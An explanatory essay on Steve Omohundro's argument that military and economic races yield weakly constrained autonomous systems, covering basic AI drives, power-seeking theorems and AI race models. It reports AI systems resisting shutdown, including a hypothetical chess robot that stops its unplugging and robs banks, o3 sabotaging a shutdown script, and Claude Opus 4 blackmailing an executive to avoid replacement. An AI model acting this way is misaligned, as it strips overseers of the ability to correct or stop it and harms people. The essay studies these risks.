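# Steve Omohundro's argument that military and economic competition produces weakly constrained autonomous systems

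## What did Omohundro argue about competition and autonomous systems?

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that military and economic pressures push armies and firms to build machines that act without waiting for a person, and that such machines will tend to do harm unless their designers take great care. He proposed using mathematical proof to limit the machines' behaviour. Omohundro has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and was a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, according to the notes for *The ethical implications of artificial intelligence*, an episode of the podcast How Researchers Changed the World.

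The work began as a keynote at an Oxford conference in December 2012. In the abstract, posted as *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2012) wrote that self-driving vehicles, rapid financial transactions and military drones will bring about autonomous systems, but he did not mention arms races. Competition was more prominent in the February 2013 preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013), whose abstract begins, "Military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems." On the same day, he put much of the argument on his website in a series of short posts. The journal version came out in 2014, in a special issue on the risks of general AI. The issue's editor, the philosopher Vincent Müller, reprinted it in the book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

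In the slides *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro defines an autonomous system as one that acts toward a goal in ways its designers did not plan in advance. A washing machine that runs its cycle unattended is not autonomous in this sense. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before the system takes it. A constraint is a limit on what the system can do or use, such as fixed hardware, a cap on resources or a reliable off switch. A race is a contest in which each developer gains by building or deploying before its rivals. Omohundro calls this an "arms race", using the term loosely to cover traders as well as armies. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), military competition over AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, though haste in fielding systems is still a danger.

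### Speed, haste and cheap copies

Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that most software at the time behaved in pre-programmed ways, with a human in the loop for any new kind of action. Waiting for that person slows the system down, and a rival whose machine needs no approval can act while the person is still thinking. His examples are high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter; auction sniping, where the bidding comes down to the last moments of a sale; missile defence, where people can die if an interception comes late; and cyber conflict. He thought the pressure for speed was strongest in the military cases, though he offered no comparison to support that ranking.

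The pressure for speed differs across these examples. In trading, the deadline comes from the other traders, so each time one firm gets faster, the rest must get faster to compete, and there is no obvious place to stop. A rocket in flight sets a fixed deadline, and a defender who meets it gains little from more speed until the attacker builds a faster rocket. A fast system also need not be autonomous. A program that snipes auctions can beat every human bidder by following one fixed rule, without ever choosing a new action. The need for speed explains why machines replace people in these tasks, but not yet why those machines should make choices of their own.

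In October 2014, Omohundro gave a talk with the same title as the paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. Under the heading "Arms Races", one slide lists three aims: act faster, act smarter, be confusing. An opponent can learn and exploit a fixed rule, so the aim of being confusing would be a reason to want real autonomy. The slide doesn't give this reasoning, only the list.

Omohundro also described pressure to build systems quickly. In a passage of the journal version that Defense One quoted in *Could smarter robots turn against their masters?*, he wrote that the military wants systems more powerful than an adversary's and wants to deploy them first, which can lead to development on "a more rapid time schedule than might otherwise be desired". A claim about careless design could most naturally rest on this short passage, but it doesn't specify which part of the work would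 be rushed. Testing is the obvious candidate, and Omohundro had reason to worry about it. In the posts that accompany *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, he lists software failures such as the loss of a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the miscalculated radiation doses that killed at least eight patients in Panama City. But he uses them to show that ordinary engineering practice already lets serious bugs through, and he does not blame any of them on pressure to keep up with a rival.

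Cost is another reason to remove people from a system, apart from speed. Software that needs no staff costs very little to copy, whereas each copy of a system that relies on human judgement needs more people. Omohundro's example is a proposal for programs that would run web businesses by themselves. They would rent out storage space or server time, take payment in bitcoin, and hire people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for jobs they couldn't do. Once one of these programs made money, its owner would copy it. Omohundro expected this to lead to "automated business arms races" that would speed up development further. The cost comparison is sound but limited, and the arms races are a prediction supported only by a single proposal.

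Omohundro's October 2014 slides devote much more space to the commercial side. He cites a McKinsey estimate of a $50 trillion opportunity by 2025, half of it in knowledge work, and compares it with a world GDP of $72 trillion. He also discusses Foxconn, the contract manufacturer that assembles the iPhone. It had 1.3 million employees earning about $8,000 a year, and its robots cost $25,000 each, or roughly three years' pay. In 2011 its head, Terry Gou, announced plans for a million robots within three years. By Omohundro's figures, the company had built 30,000. The case concerns automation in general rather than machines that choose new actions, but it suggests that a strong incentive may not lead to quick deployment.

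In Omohundro's argument, competition creates the pressure to build autonomous systems, and cheap hardware mainly makes them feasible. He pointed out that an iPad 2 was as powerful as the Cray 2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, and that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for half a century. He granted that the computing power of the human brain is hard to estimate, but adopted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that hardware on that level would be cheap and plentiful "in the next decade or so". Based on both the competition and the hardware, he forecast in February 2013 that people would be building and using "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so", which means by about 2023 or a few years after. He gave no probability and did not say what would count as very powerful. He also gave little support for the step from enough hardware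 to working systems, beyond mentioning his own papers on speeding up neural computation.

### The military documents

As evidence that armed forces wanted such systems, Omohundro cited a Washington Post article and, through it, two American documents. The earlier one, the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), is a research plan by Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist. Dahm wrote that autonomous systems could bring "significant time-domain operational advantages" against an enemy that plans and decides only as fast as people can. He also wrote that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes".

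Omohundro presented this last remark as a prediction, and it reads like one, although Dahm had said that the study was neither a prediction nor a forecast. Dahm concluded from it that people and machines must work more closely together, through better interfaces and perhaps even drugs or implants, alongside a much wider use of autonomy. In his covering letter, he also gave a motive unrelated to speed, which even an air force with no rivals would have had. He wanted to cut running costs, and autonomy would reduce the largest of them, manpower.

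The later document is the *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which buys ground robots for the US Army and Marine Corps. It describes a push for more autonomy, with "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. That statement appears in a passage about sensors and other payloads and covers unmanned ground vehicles in general, including robots that clear mines and inspect bombs, although Omohundro presented it as a goal for ground-based weapons systems. Army researchers had built prototypes that carried machine guns, but the office described the safety and political questions about lethal systems as unresolved. It also counted safety among the most significant obstacles to fielding autonomous vehicles of any kind. The office expected autonomy to reduce operators' work and improve performance where communications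 are poor. The roadmap is good evidence that the office wanted more autonomy, but weak evidence that pressure from a rival was speeding up its efforts.

### Where weak constraints enter

Omohundro adds the idea that the resulting systems will have weak constraints in *Some simple systems would be very harmful* (2013), a post about how to stop dangerous systems once powerful designs are widely available. He observes that a simple change to a good design's utility function, the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is, is enough to make it harmful. Harmful systems are free of the limits that guarantee safety, so they can act more aggressively and get more out of their resources. A safe system therefore needs more resources than a harmful one to match it.

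Omohundro (2013) set out the limits he had in mind in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*. A system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in ways that keep these limits intact. These limits would put a system at a disadvantage. A system that may not take over idle computers has fewer computers to use, and one that halts whenever a reading falls outside tight bounds will sometimes halt unnecessarily while its opponent carries on. In *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro adds that designers can counteract the basic AI drives, meaning subgoals such as self-protection that help with almost any goal, but that this also has drawbacks.

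Omohundro does not say how much constraints reduce the useful work a system gets from each unit of resource, though this greatly affects whether it can compete. If they reduce it by a fifth, the system needs 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, the resources of an unconstrained rival to match it. If they reduce it by nine tenths, it needs ten times as much. A rich army or company could supply the extra quarter for years, but hardly any could supply ten times a rival's resources.

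Omohundro thinks an attacker with a large enough multiple of a defender's resources will win, but below that multiple the weaker side sometimes seems able to hold out for long periods. If so, a constrained system can fall some way behind and still survive, which makes the problem look somewhat milder. Constraints would be a greater disadvantage for systems meant to stop harmful ones, because those systems need a decisive surplus of resources. He leaves open how large that surplus must be.

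Omohundro states that rivals hurry one another, that they have reasons to remove the human, and that safety limits consume resources. Together, these points naturally suggest a selection argument: competition favours developers who remove constraints, so weakly constrained systems come to dominate. However, he makes these points separately in the 2013 posts. The parity argument compares safe systems with harmful ones that somebody has to stop, which is a different situation from two firms deciding how much to spend on safety.

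The claim that competition produces weakly constrained systems needs extra premises. A developer must stand to lose more by being slow than by having an accident, and buyers must be unable to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, or must not care. Neither premise is absurd, but both need an argument, and Omohundro's favourite example, missile defence, counts against them because its designers have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost lives. Formal models of AI races make such premises explicit. In his acknowledgements, Omohundro thanks Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who helped develop one of these models.

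Haste can also produce weakly constrained systems, and this explanation needs fewer assumptions than the one based on selection. The mildest type of harmful system Omohundro lists is the "sloppy" one, which its makers intended to be safe but designed badly. A developer in a hurry can build such a system without deciding to weaken any constraints. Omohundro does not draw this connection himself.

The closest support for the missing step in Omohundro's argument is in a part of the Air Force report that his posts and slides do not quote. Dahm explained that a highly autonomous system can face so many different situations that engineers can test only an insignificant fraction of them. With the methods of 2010, the Air Force could therefore certify only fairly low levels of autonomy. Adversaries might field systems with far more autonomy without certifying them, and could gain a significant advantage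 by doing so. The selection claim depends on this kind of pressure, in which a safety requirement slows one side and the other gains by ignoring it. But Dahm did not recommend dropping the requirement. He wanted the Air Force to lead research into better methods of verification, and he thought the problem might take a decade or more to solve. The report therefore also shows a competitor planning, at least on paper, to respond to the pressure with more work on safety.

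### Reception in 2014

Taylor & Francis made the paper free to read and sent out a press release in April 2014. According to Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, the paper was downloaded 10,000 times in the first week and is the most downloaded in the journal's history. For comparison, the editorial of the same special issue, Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), had 1,075 views on the Taylor & Francis site by June 2015.

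Competition was a small part of the media coverage. The press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), begins with a chess computer that might be a sore loser and has one sentence on military and economic pressures. Another copy of the release has the words "chess robots to cause judgment day" in its web address. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) collected links to 17 articles. Four of the web addresses mention an arms race, while ten mention robots rising or killing, Skynet, an apocalypse or human extinction. He wrote that most of the articles were about the dangers of uncontrolled AI and that some also discussed how to develop it safely.

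Patrick Tucker's *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* is typical in explaining the chess robot that resists unplugging and mentioning the US military's plans only in the last paragraph. Tucker also reports Omohundro's remedy as slowing down, which would directly address a race, but in the paper Omohundro mainly proposes building limited and provably safe systems first. The article that quoted the passage on deploying before the adversary was an exception. Defense One warned in its subheading about "the military's rush to build fully autonomous systems".

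## Why would systems built under this pressure act against people?

Competition may explain why an army or a firm builds a machine that acts without approval, but not why the machine would then resist its operators or take what belongs to other people. To explain that, Omohundro relied on an earlier paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), in which he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources, even if the goals look harmless. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals because those subgoals help with so many final goals.

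### Two routes to rationality

Omohundro argues that the drives follow from rationality in the economists' sense. A rational system picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average desirability of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. In his early papers, he argued that self-improvement makes systems rational. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that self-improving systems converge on a design from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics.

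In the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay $10 for each preferred move, they can spend $30 and end up where they started. Competitors gain by finding such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only those already being exploited. A system that can inspect its own design has reason to remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

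The 2014 article adds that a system can be rational without self-improvement if designers build it that way from the start. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of designing the weapon control system of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is insufficient because it ignores cost. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and is often so inaccurate that it will land in a field. The controller should therefore fire only when doing so would prevent more than $100,000 in expected harm.

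Suppose that stopping a rocket costs $100,000 and that the rocket has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, so the controller should hold fire. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $500,000 and it should shoot. The break-even point is 1%, or about 1.1% if interceptions succeed only nine times in ten. A shortage of interceptors can change the answer. If only two are left and a larger attack is likely, the controller should weigh the harm they could prevent later instead of their price, and it may do better to let the 5% rocket through. The designers also have to decide how much a human life counts in the damage figure.

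A utility function can represent all of these trade-offs. Omohundro cites a large economics literature showing that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently, and he infers that designers of important systems will want to maximise expected utility. In this example they would do so out of care, and a designer with no rival would have much the same reason. An arms race only complicates the problem, for instance when an attacker fires many rockets at once. This part of the argument therefore depends less on competition than the article's opening suggests.

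### The formula and its cost

Omohundro also states the rule in general form. Time runs in steps from 1 to n. At each step t the system receives a sensory input sₜ and then takes an action aₜ. The utility function U gives a number to every complete sequence of inputs, and the probability distribution P gives the chance of each sequence for a given series of actions. The rational action at step t is:

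aₜ = argmax Σ U(s₁, …, sₙ) · P(s₁, …, sₙ | a₁, …, aₙ)

For each possible action, the system takes every sequence of inputs that could still follow, multiplies the value of the resulting future by its probability, and adds up the results. "Argmax" means that the system chooses the action with the highest total, on the assumption that it will choose its later actions in the same way.

With S possible inputs, A possible actions and n time steps, a direct calculation takes on the order of n·Sⁿ·Aⁿ steps. For ten inputs, ten actions and ten time steps, that is about 10²¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 17 minutes to make one decision, which is too long for a system under pressure to act within seconds. With an eleventh time step, it would need more than 30 hours.

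Omohundro therefore claims only that systems will be approximately rational. He calls a system "rationally shaped" if it comes as close to perfect rationality as its computing resources allow. With very little computing power, the best design is a fixed response to each input. As computing power grows, it becomes worthwhile for the system to learn, then to remember particular events, deliberate, reason about reasoning, and finally redesign itself. In his slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), he argues that real systems are irrational but not arbitrarily so, because something shaped them for a purpose, as economies shape corporations to make profits. A design that regularly wasted its resources or let itself be destroyed would usually serve its purpose badly.

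Omohundro concludes that sufficiently powerful systems still have all the drives. He adds that weaker systems, which can't yet act fully on their motivations, will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. This second claim comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a controller that follows a fixed rule has no model of a future in which it owns more computers, and so has nothing that would lead it to seek them. The argument works for systems that can already predict what they would gain from more resources or lose by being turned off, but Omohundro does not say how good those predictions have to be.

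### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains the drives with a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The function has no term for people, so harm to them does not affect how the robot ranks its options.

The first drives are self-protective. A chess-playing robot can't win games while unplugged, so actions that keep it powered score higher than actions that let it be turned off. If a roboticist is likely to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist scores higher still. The robot would also protect its goal. Reprogramming it to play checkers as well would make it play less chess, and it would resist because it judges the change by its present utility function. Having copies in different places would protect it further, because no single accident could destroy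 them all.

Omohundro gives three exceptions to his claim that systems protect their goals from change. A system's utility function might reward changes to itself. A system might delete rarely used parts of its utility function if storing them takes too many resources. Or it might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to opponents as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. In 2013 he added bargains, in which, for example, a defeated military system accepts a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. He regards all these cases as rare. But deterrence and surrender are common in war, so the goals of armed systems might change more often than the chess example suggests.

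The chess robot develops drives to acquire resources because computing power improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Acquiring resources early is better because the robot can use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Omohundro expects machines to have a first-mover advantage much like the one he describes for the people who build them.

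Efficiency drives lead a system to make better use of the resources it already has. The robot uses resources once to improve its search algorithm, and the improvement helps in every later game. The system should also move resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. Most of this is harmless, and engineers do it all the time, but by this measure a safety check that uses computing time and never helps to win a game is waste.

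The self-improvement drives lead a system to redesign itself completely. To do so, it needs an accurate model of its own design and an explicit statement of its goal, and it tries to repair any remaining irrationality. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent this by blocking the system's access to its own code, because a capable system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building another agent to do the work.

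The law professor Peter Salib disputes the drive to self-improvement in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable successor threatens the original system for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. Suppose a paperclip-making system builds a better one and copies its own goal into it. If each system's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib predicts that systems of roughly human ability would see this danger and prefer to wait until they could control their successors.

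Salib's objection sets two of Omohundro's drives against each other, because a system's drive to protect its goals gives it a reason not to improve itself. Omohundro noticed this tension and expected systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves, but he did not consider that they might decide not to. Salib grants that an arms race could still push systems into improvements that each would rather avoid, though he thinks AI systems could cooperate to prevent this more easily than people can. His argument also does not rule out human developers building the successor themselves.

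### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the claim about resources into theorems. They model a universe divided into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region, and it always finds the best strategy. The important case is a region whose state does not matter to the agent, which represents where people live.

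If the agent can collect resources in the human region at no lasting cost, then at least one of its best strategies involves doing so. This is a weak result, because leaving the region alone might be just as good. But if the resources also let the agent reach a better outcome elsewhere, every best strategy involves collecting them. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, an agent might be able to reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without the extra resources and 130 with them. If the state of the human region can change its utility by at most 20, the agent still collects the resources. If the state can change it by 40, the theorem no longer applies.

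Collecting resources need not mean violence. In the model, an agent trades with people as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. To illustrate extreme indifference, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe made of bits. The agent gets energy by burning bits, uses energy to flip them, and gains utility from bits set to one. If it places no value on one region, and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it values ones there, it still leaves at most one zero, so it overrides any other arrangement the inhabitants wanted.

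These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming omniscience, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The theorems support the drive to acquire resources much better than the drive to avoid shutdown.

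In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about how many possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a simple example, a system can end up in one of five states, only one of which is being off. If every arrangement of rewards across those states is equally likely, the off state will be the best one only a fifth of the time. Most arrangements therefore favour staying on, because there are more ways to be on than off.

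### Do useful subgoals become drives?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this kind of count is little help in predicting what any particular system will do. A system that gives its highest reward to shutdown will shut down, however many other arrangements of the same rewards would have kept it running. The count also depends on how the options are described. If designers replaced the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the system counts sheep forever, the same theorem would imply that most arrangements of the rewards lead the system to enter the network. If a sensible system would treat the network as just another way of being off, the number of states was not a good guide to its behaviour.

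Thorstad also separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things. The chess robot lacks this restraint because Omohundro gave it only one goal. Omohundro accepts that other goals could counteract the drives, so he and Thorstad disagree largely about how hard it is to build those goals into a system.

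The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that whether "most" goals favour power depends on which goals one counts and how likely each is, and that developers do not choose goals at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce a system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies by treating possible human override as a disadvantage for a system whatever its goal, which avoids assumptions about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

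Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends Omohundro's claim that such systems would have drives to survive and acquire resources. He draws a system's goals at random, to represent ignorance about them, and proves that if one position offers all the options of another and some more, the system is more likely to choose the first. Survival is usually such a position, because a working system can stay inactive, which is all a destroyed one can do, and can also act. Having more money or computing power is another, with some idealisation. The proof uses utilities between 0 and 1, so it also answers the objection that only unbounded goals produce these drives.

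A limit on utility can still weaken the drives. Suppose a system gets a utility of 1 for winning ten chess games and 0 otherwise. If it already has a 99% chance of success, stealing more computers can raise its expected utility by at most 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 for theft would prevent it. If a robot gains utility from every further win, no fixed penalty is sure to prevent theft, because enough extra wins would outweigh it. Omohundro's example of a robot that tries to win "as many games as possible" therefore makes the drives look stronger than they would be for many ordinary tasks.

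Tarsney also finds that his result has limited use in predicting behaviour. Most real choices open some options and close others, so nobody can tell which choice gives more power without knowing the system's goals. He expects better predictions for systems with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a missile battery is far from that position.

### Tests on language models

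Thorstad doubts that modern systems would pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give tumours to all living people to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But this is weak evidence, because what a model says in a conversation may differ from what it does when it can act.

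In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had models solve simple maths problems on a computer they controlled and warned them partway through that a script would shut the machine down. When the instructions did not mention accepting shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to reconcile two instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. They repeated the test, clearly stating that shutdown took priority, and o3 stopped interfering. Palisade later tested more models and found that some interfered in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions not to.

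Also in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In a version where the replacement would also have a different goal, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, it tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

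The dispute over the shutdown test is partly about what counts as a drive. Omohundro's argument does not require a system to value survival for its own sake, so a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems fits it well. A clearer instruction can sometimes counteract the tendency with almost no downside, as DeepMind found, but Palisade's later tests show that instructions do not always work. Small changes in wording have large effects, which suggests that the behaviour comes more from a trained habit of completing tasks than from calculating expected utility. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, still described the empirical evidence on such goals as limited.

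### Would a weapon controller have these drives?

The Iron Dome controller and the chess robot may both maximise expected utility, but the robot has almost unlimited abilities. Although its goal is narrow, it understands plugs, roboticists and banks, and can act on all of them. An ordinary chess program can only output moves, and the controller in Omohundro's example can only choose which rockets to shoot at. It has no action for resisting an operator, and it needs to predict where rockets will land, not what its operators will do.

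Such a controller would have no drive to prevent shutdown, copy itself or acquire money, however well its designers optimised it. It would save interceptors for later rockets, and might defend its own battery if the designers gave the battery a value, but only as part of its job. It could still kill people without any such drive, by making a bad estimate or misidentifying an aircraft.

Of Omohundro's examples of competition, cyber conflict is most like the chess robot's situation. A program that defends a network may need to copy itself, take control of other machines and lock intruders out, and self-protection and resource acquisition require the same abilities. If the program can also predict that an operator's command will stop its work, and its utility function gives no weight to obeying, blocking the command could score higher than letting it through.

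## Do competitors in a race loosen the limits on their systems?

The designers of a program that defends a network decide whether it gives any weight to obeying its operator. Omohundro thought that competition would hurry such designers, but he did not model how a race changes the care they take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did so in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They cite Omohundro's paper on the basic AI drives for the danger of AI that nobody controls carefully. They then assume that skimping on precautions makes a disaster more likely, and work out how much competing teams would skimp.

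### A race to build one decisive AI

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

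The model also assumes that every team minds losing to the same degree, called enmity (e). A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner's AI works. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that when e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

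Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d, and would then expect a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

s − d = (1 − e)s, which gives s = d/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. If the leader chose a level above d/e, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake.

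With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so a disaster follows four times out of five. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or loses (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut safety further. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can keep complete safety and still win. In all these cases the more capable team wins, as it would have if no team had cut safety, so the race changes only how dangerous the winning AI is.

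### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give the following averages when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
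| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the danger because they narrow the average gap between the best two teams. With n teams that gap is μ/(n + 1), so here it shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When teams know nothing about capabilities, extra teams raise the danger for a different reason. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are five teams.

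Information is usually harmful because a team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut to safety could decide the race. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private. And if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

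Omohundro left open how much a competitor loses by taking precautions. The model also includes a version of this in μ, which sets how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping, and the risk falls. When μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

### How this differs from Omohundro's contest

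Omohundro had in mind armies and firms that deploy many systems over many years, while Armstrong and colleagues describe one race that ends with one AI, so safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage in different ways. In the race model, precautions delay the finished product, whereas Omohundro argues that safe systems need more resources to match harmful ones, which means limits make the product less competitive while it runs. A developer could face either problem without the other. A thorough test programme may delay a missile battery that then works at full speed, and a firm can cap a program's spending in an afternoon and lose business for years as a result.

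Repeated contests also let developers learn from their mistakes. A firm whose trading program loses a lot of money can restore the limits it removed, and rivals that see the loss can do the same. In the model's single race, a loser cannot try again, so the incentive to cut precautions is stronger than it usually would be for sellers of drones or trading software. The model therefore best supports Omohundro's conclusion where one deployment could decide the contest, which is not true of most of his examples.

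### When everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster need not make competitors cautious, however bad the disaster would be. In the model, two players can each pay a cost I to deploy an AI worth V. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same for both and cancels out, so a player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

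Suppose that I is 1, D is 100 and the AI is 80% likely to be safe. Each player wants to deploy before the other once the AI is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower value stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 51.25, so a worse disaster widens the region. A player who believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AI is only 70% likely to be safe, it would deploy even an AI worth nothing.

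The result depends on what each player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares going first with going second, assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not. With an AI worth 10, going first has an expected value of −13 and going second −20, but both players would get 0 if neither deployed. The disaster cancels out of the comparison only because the model excludes this last outcome.

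In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop their technology and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Whether they race depends on how high that risk is.

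In one example, developing at top speed adds 2 to the growth rate of a firm's profits, a rival doing the same subtracts 1, and safety advances at half the top speed. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety. When the disaster risk per unit of time is below the difference, 0.5, racing is better even for the two firms together, and they cannot sustain permanent restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. High risk therefore rules out all-out racing, except that a leader may still race if the technology is already so far ahead of safety that the wait would be too long.

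Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing what rivals are doing. If firms can delay revealing new technology, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts, so at intermediate risk restraint survives only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals raises the danger, but their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Such knowledge is harmful if a team can use it only to judge whether cutting safety would win, but useful if the team can also respond to a rival's cut.

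Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops development can't restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop. When firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

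### How strong is the pull of the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the forces behind a race. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

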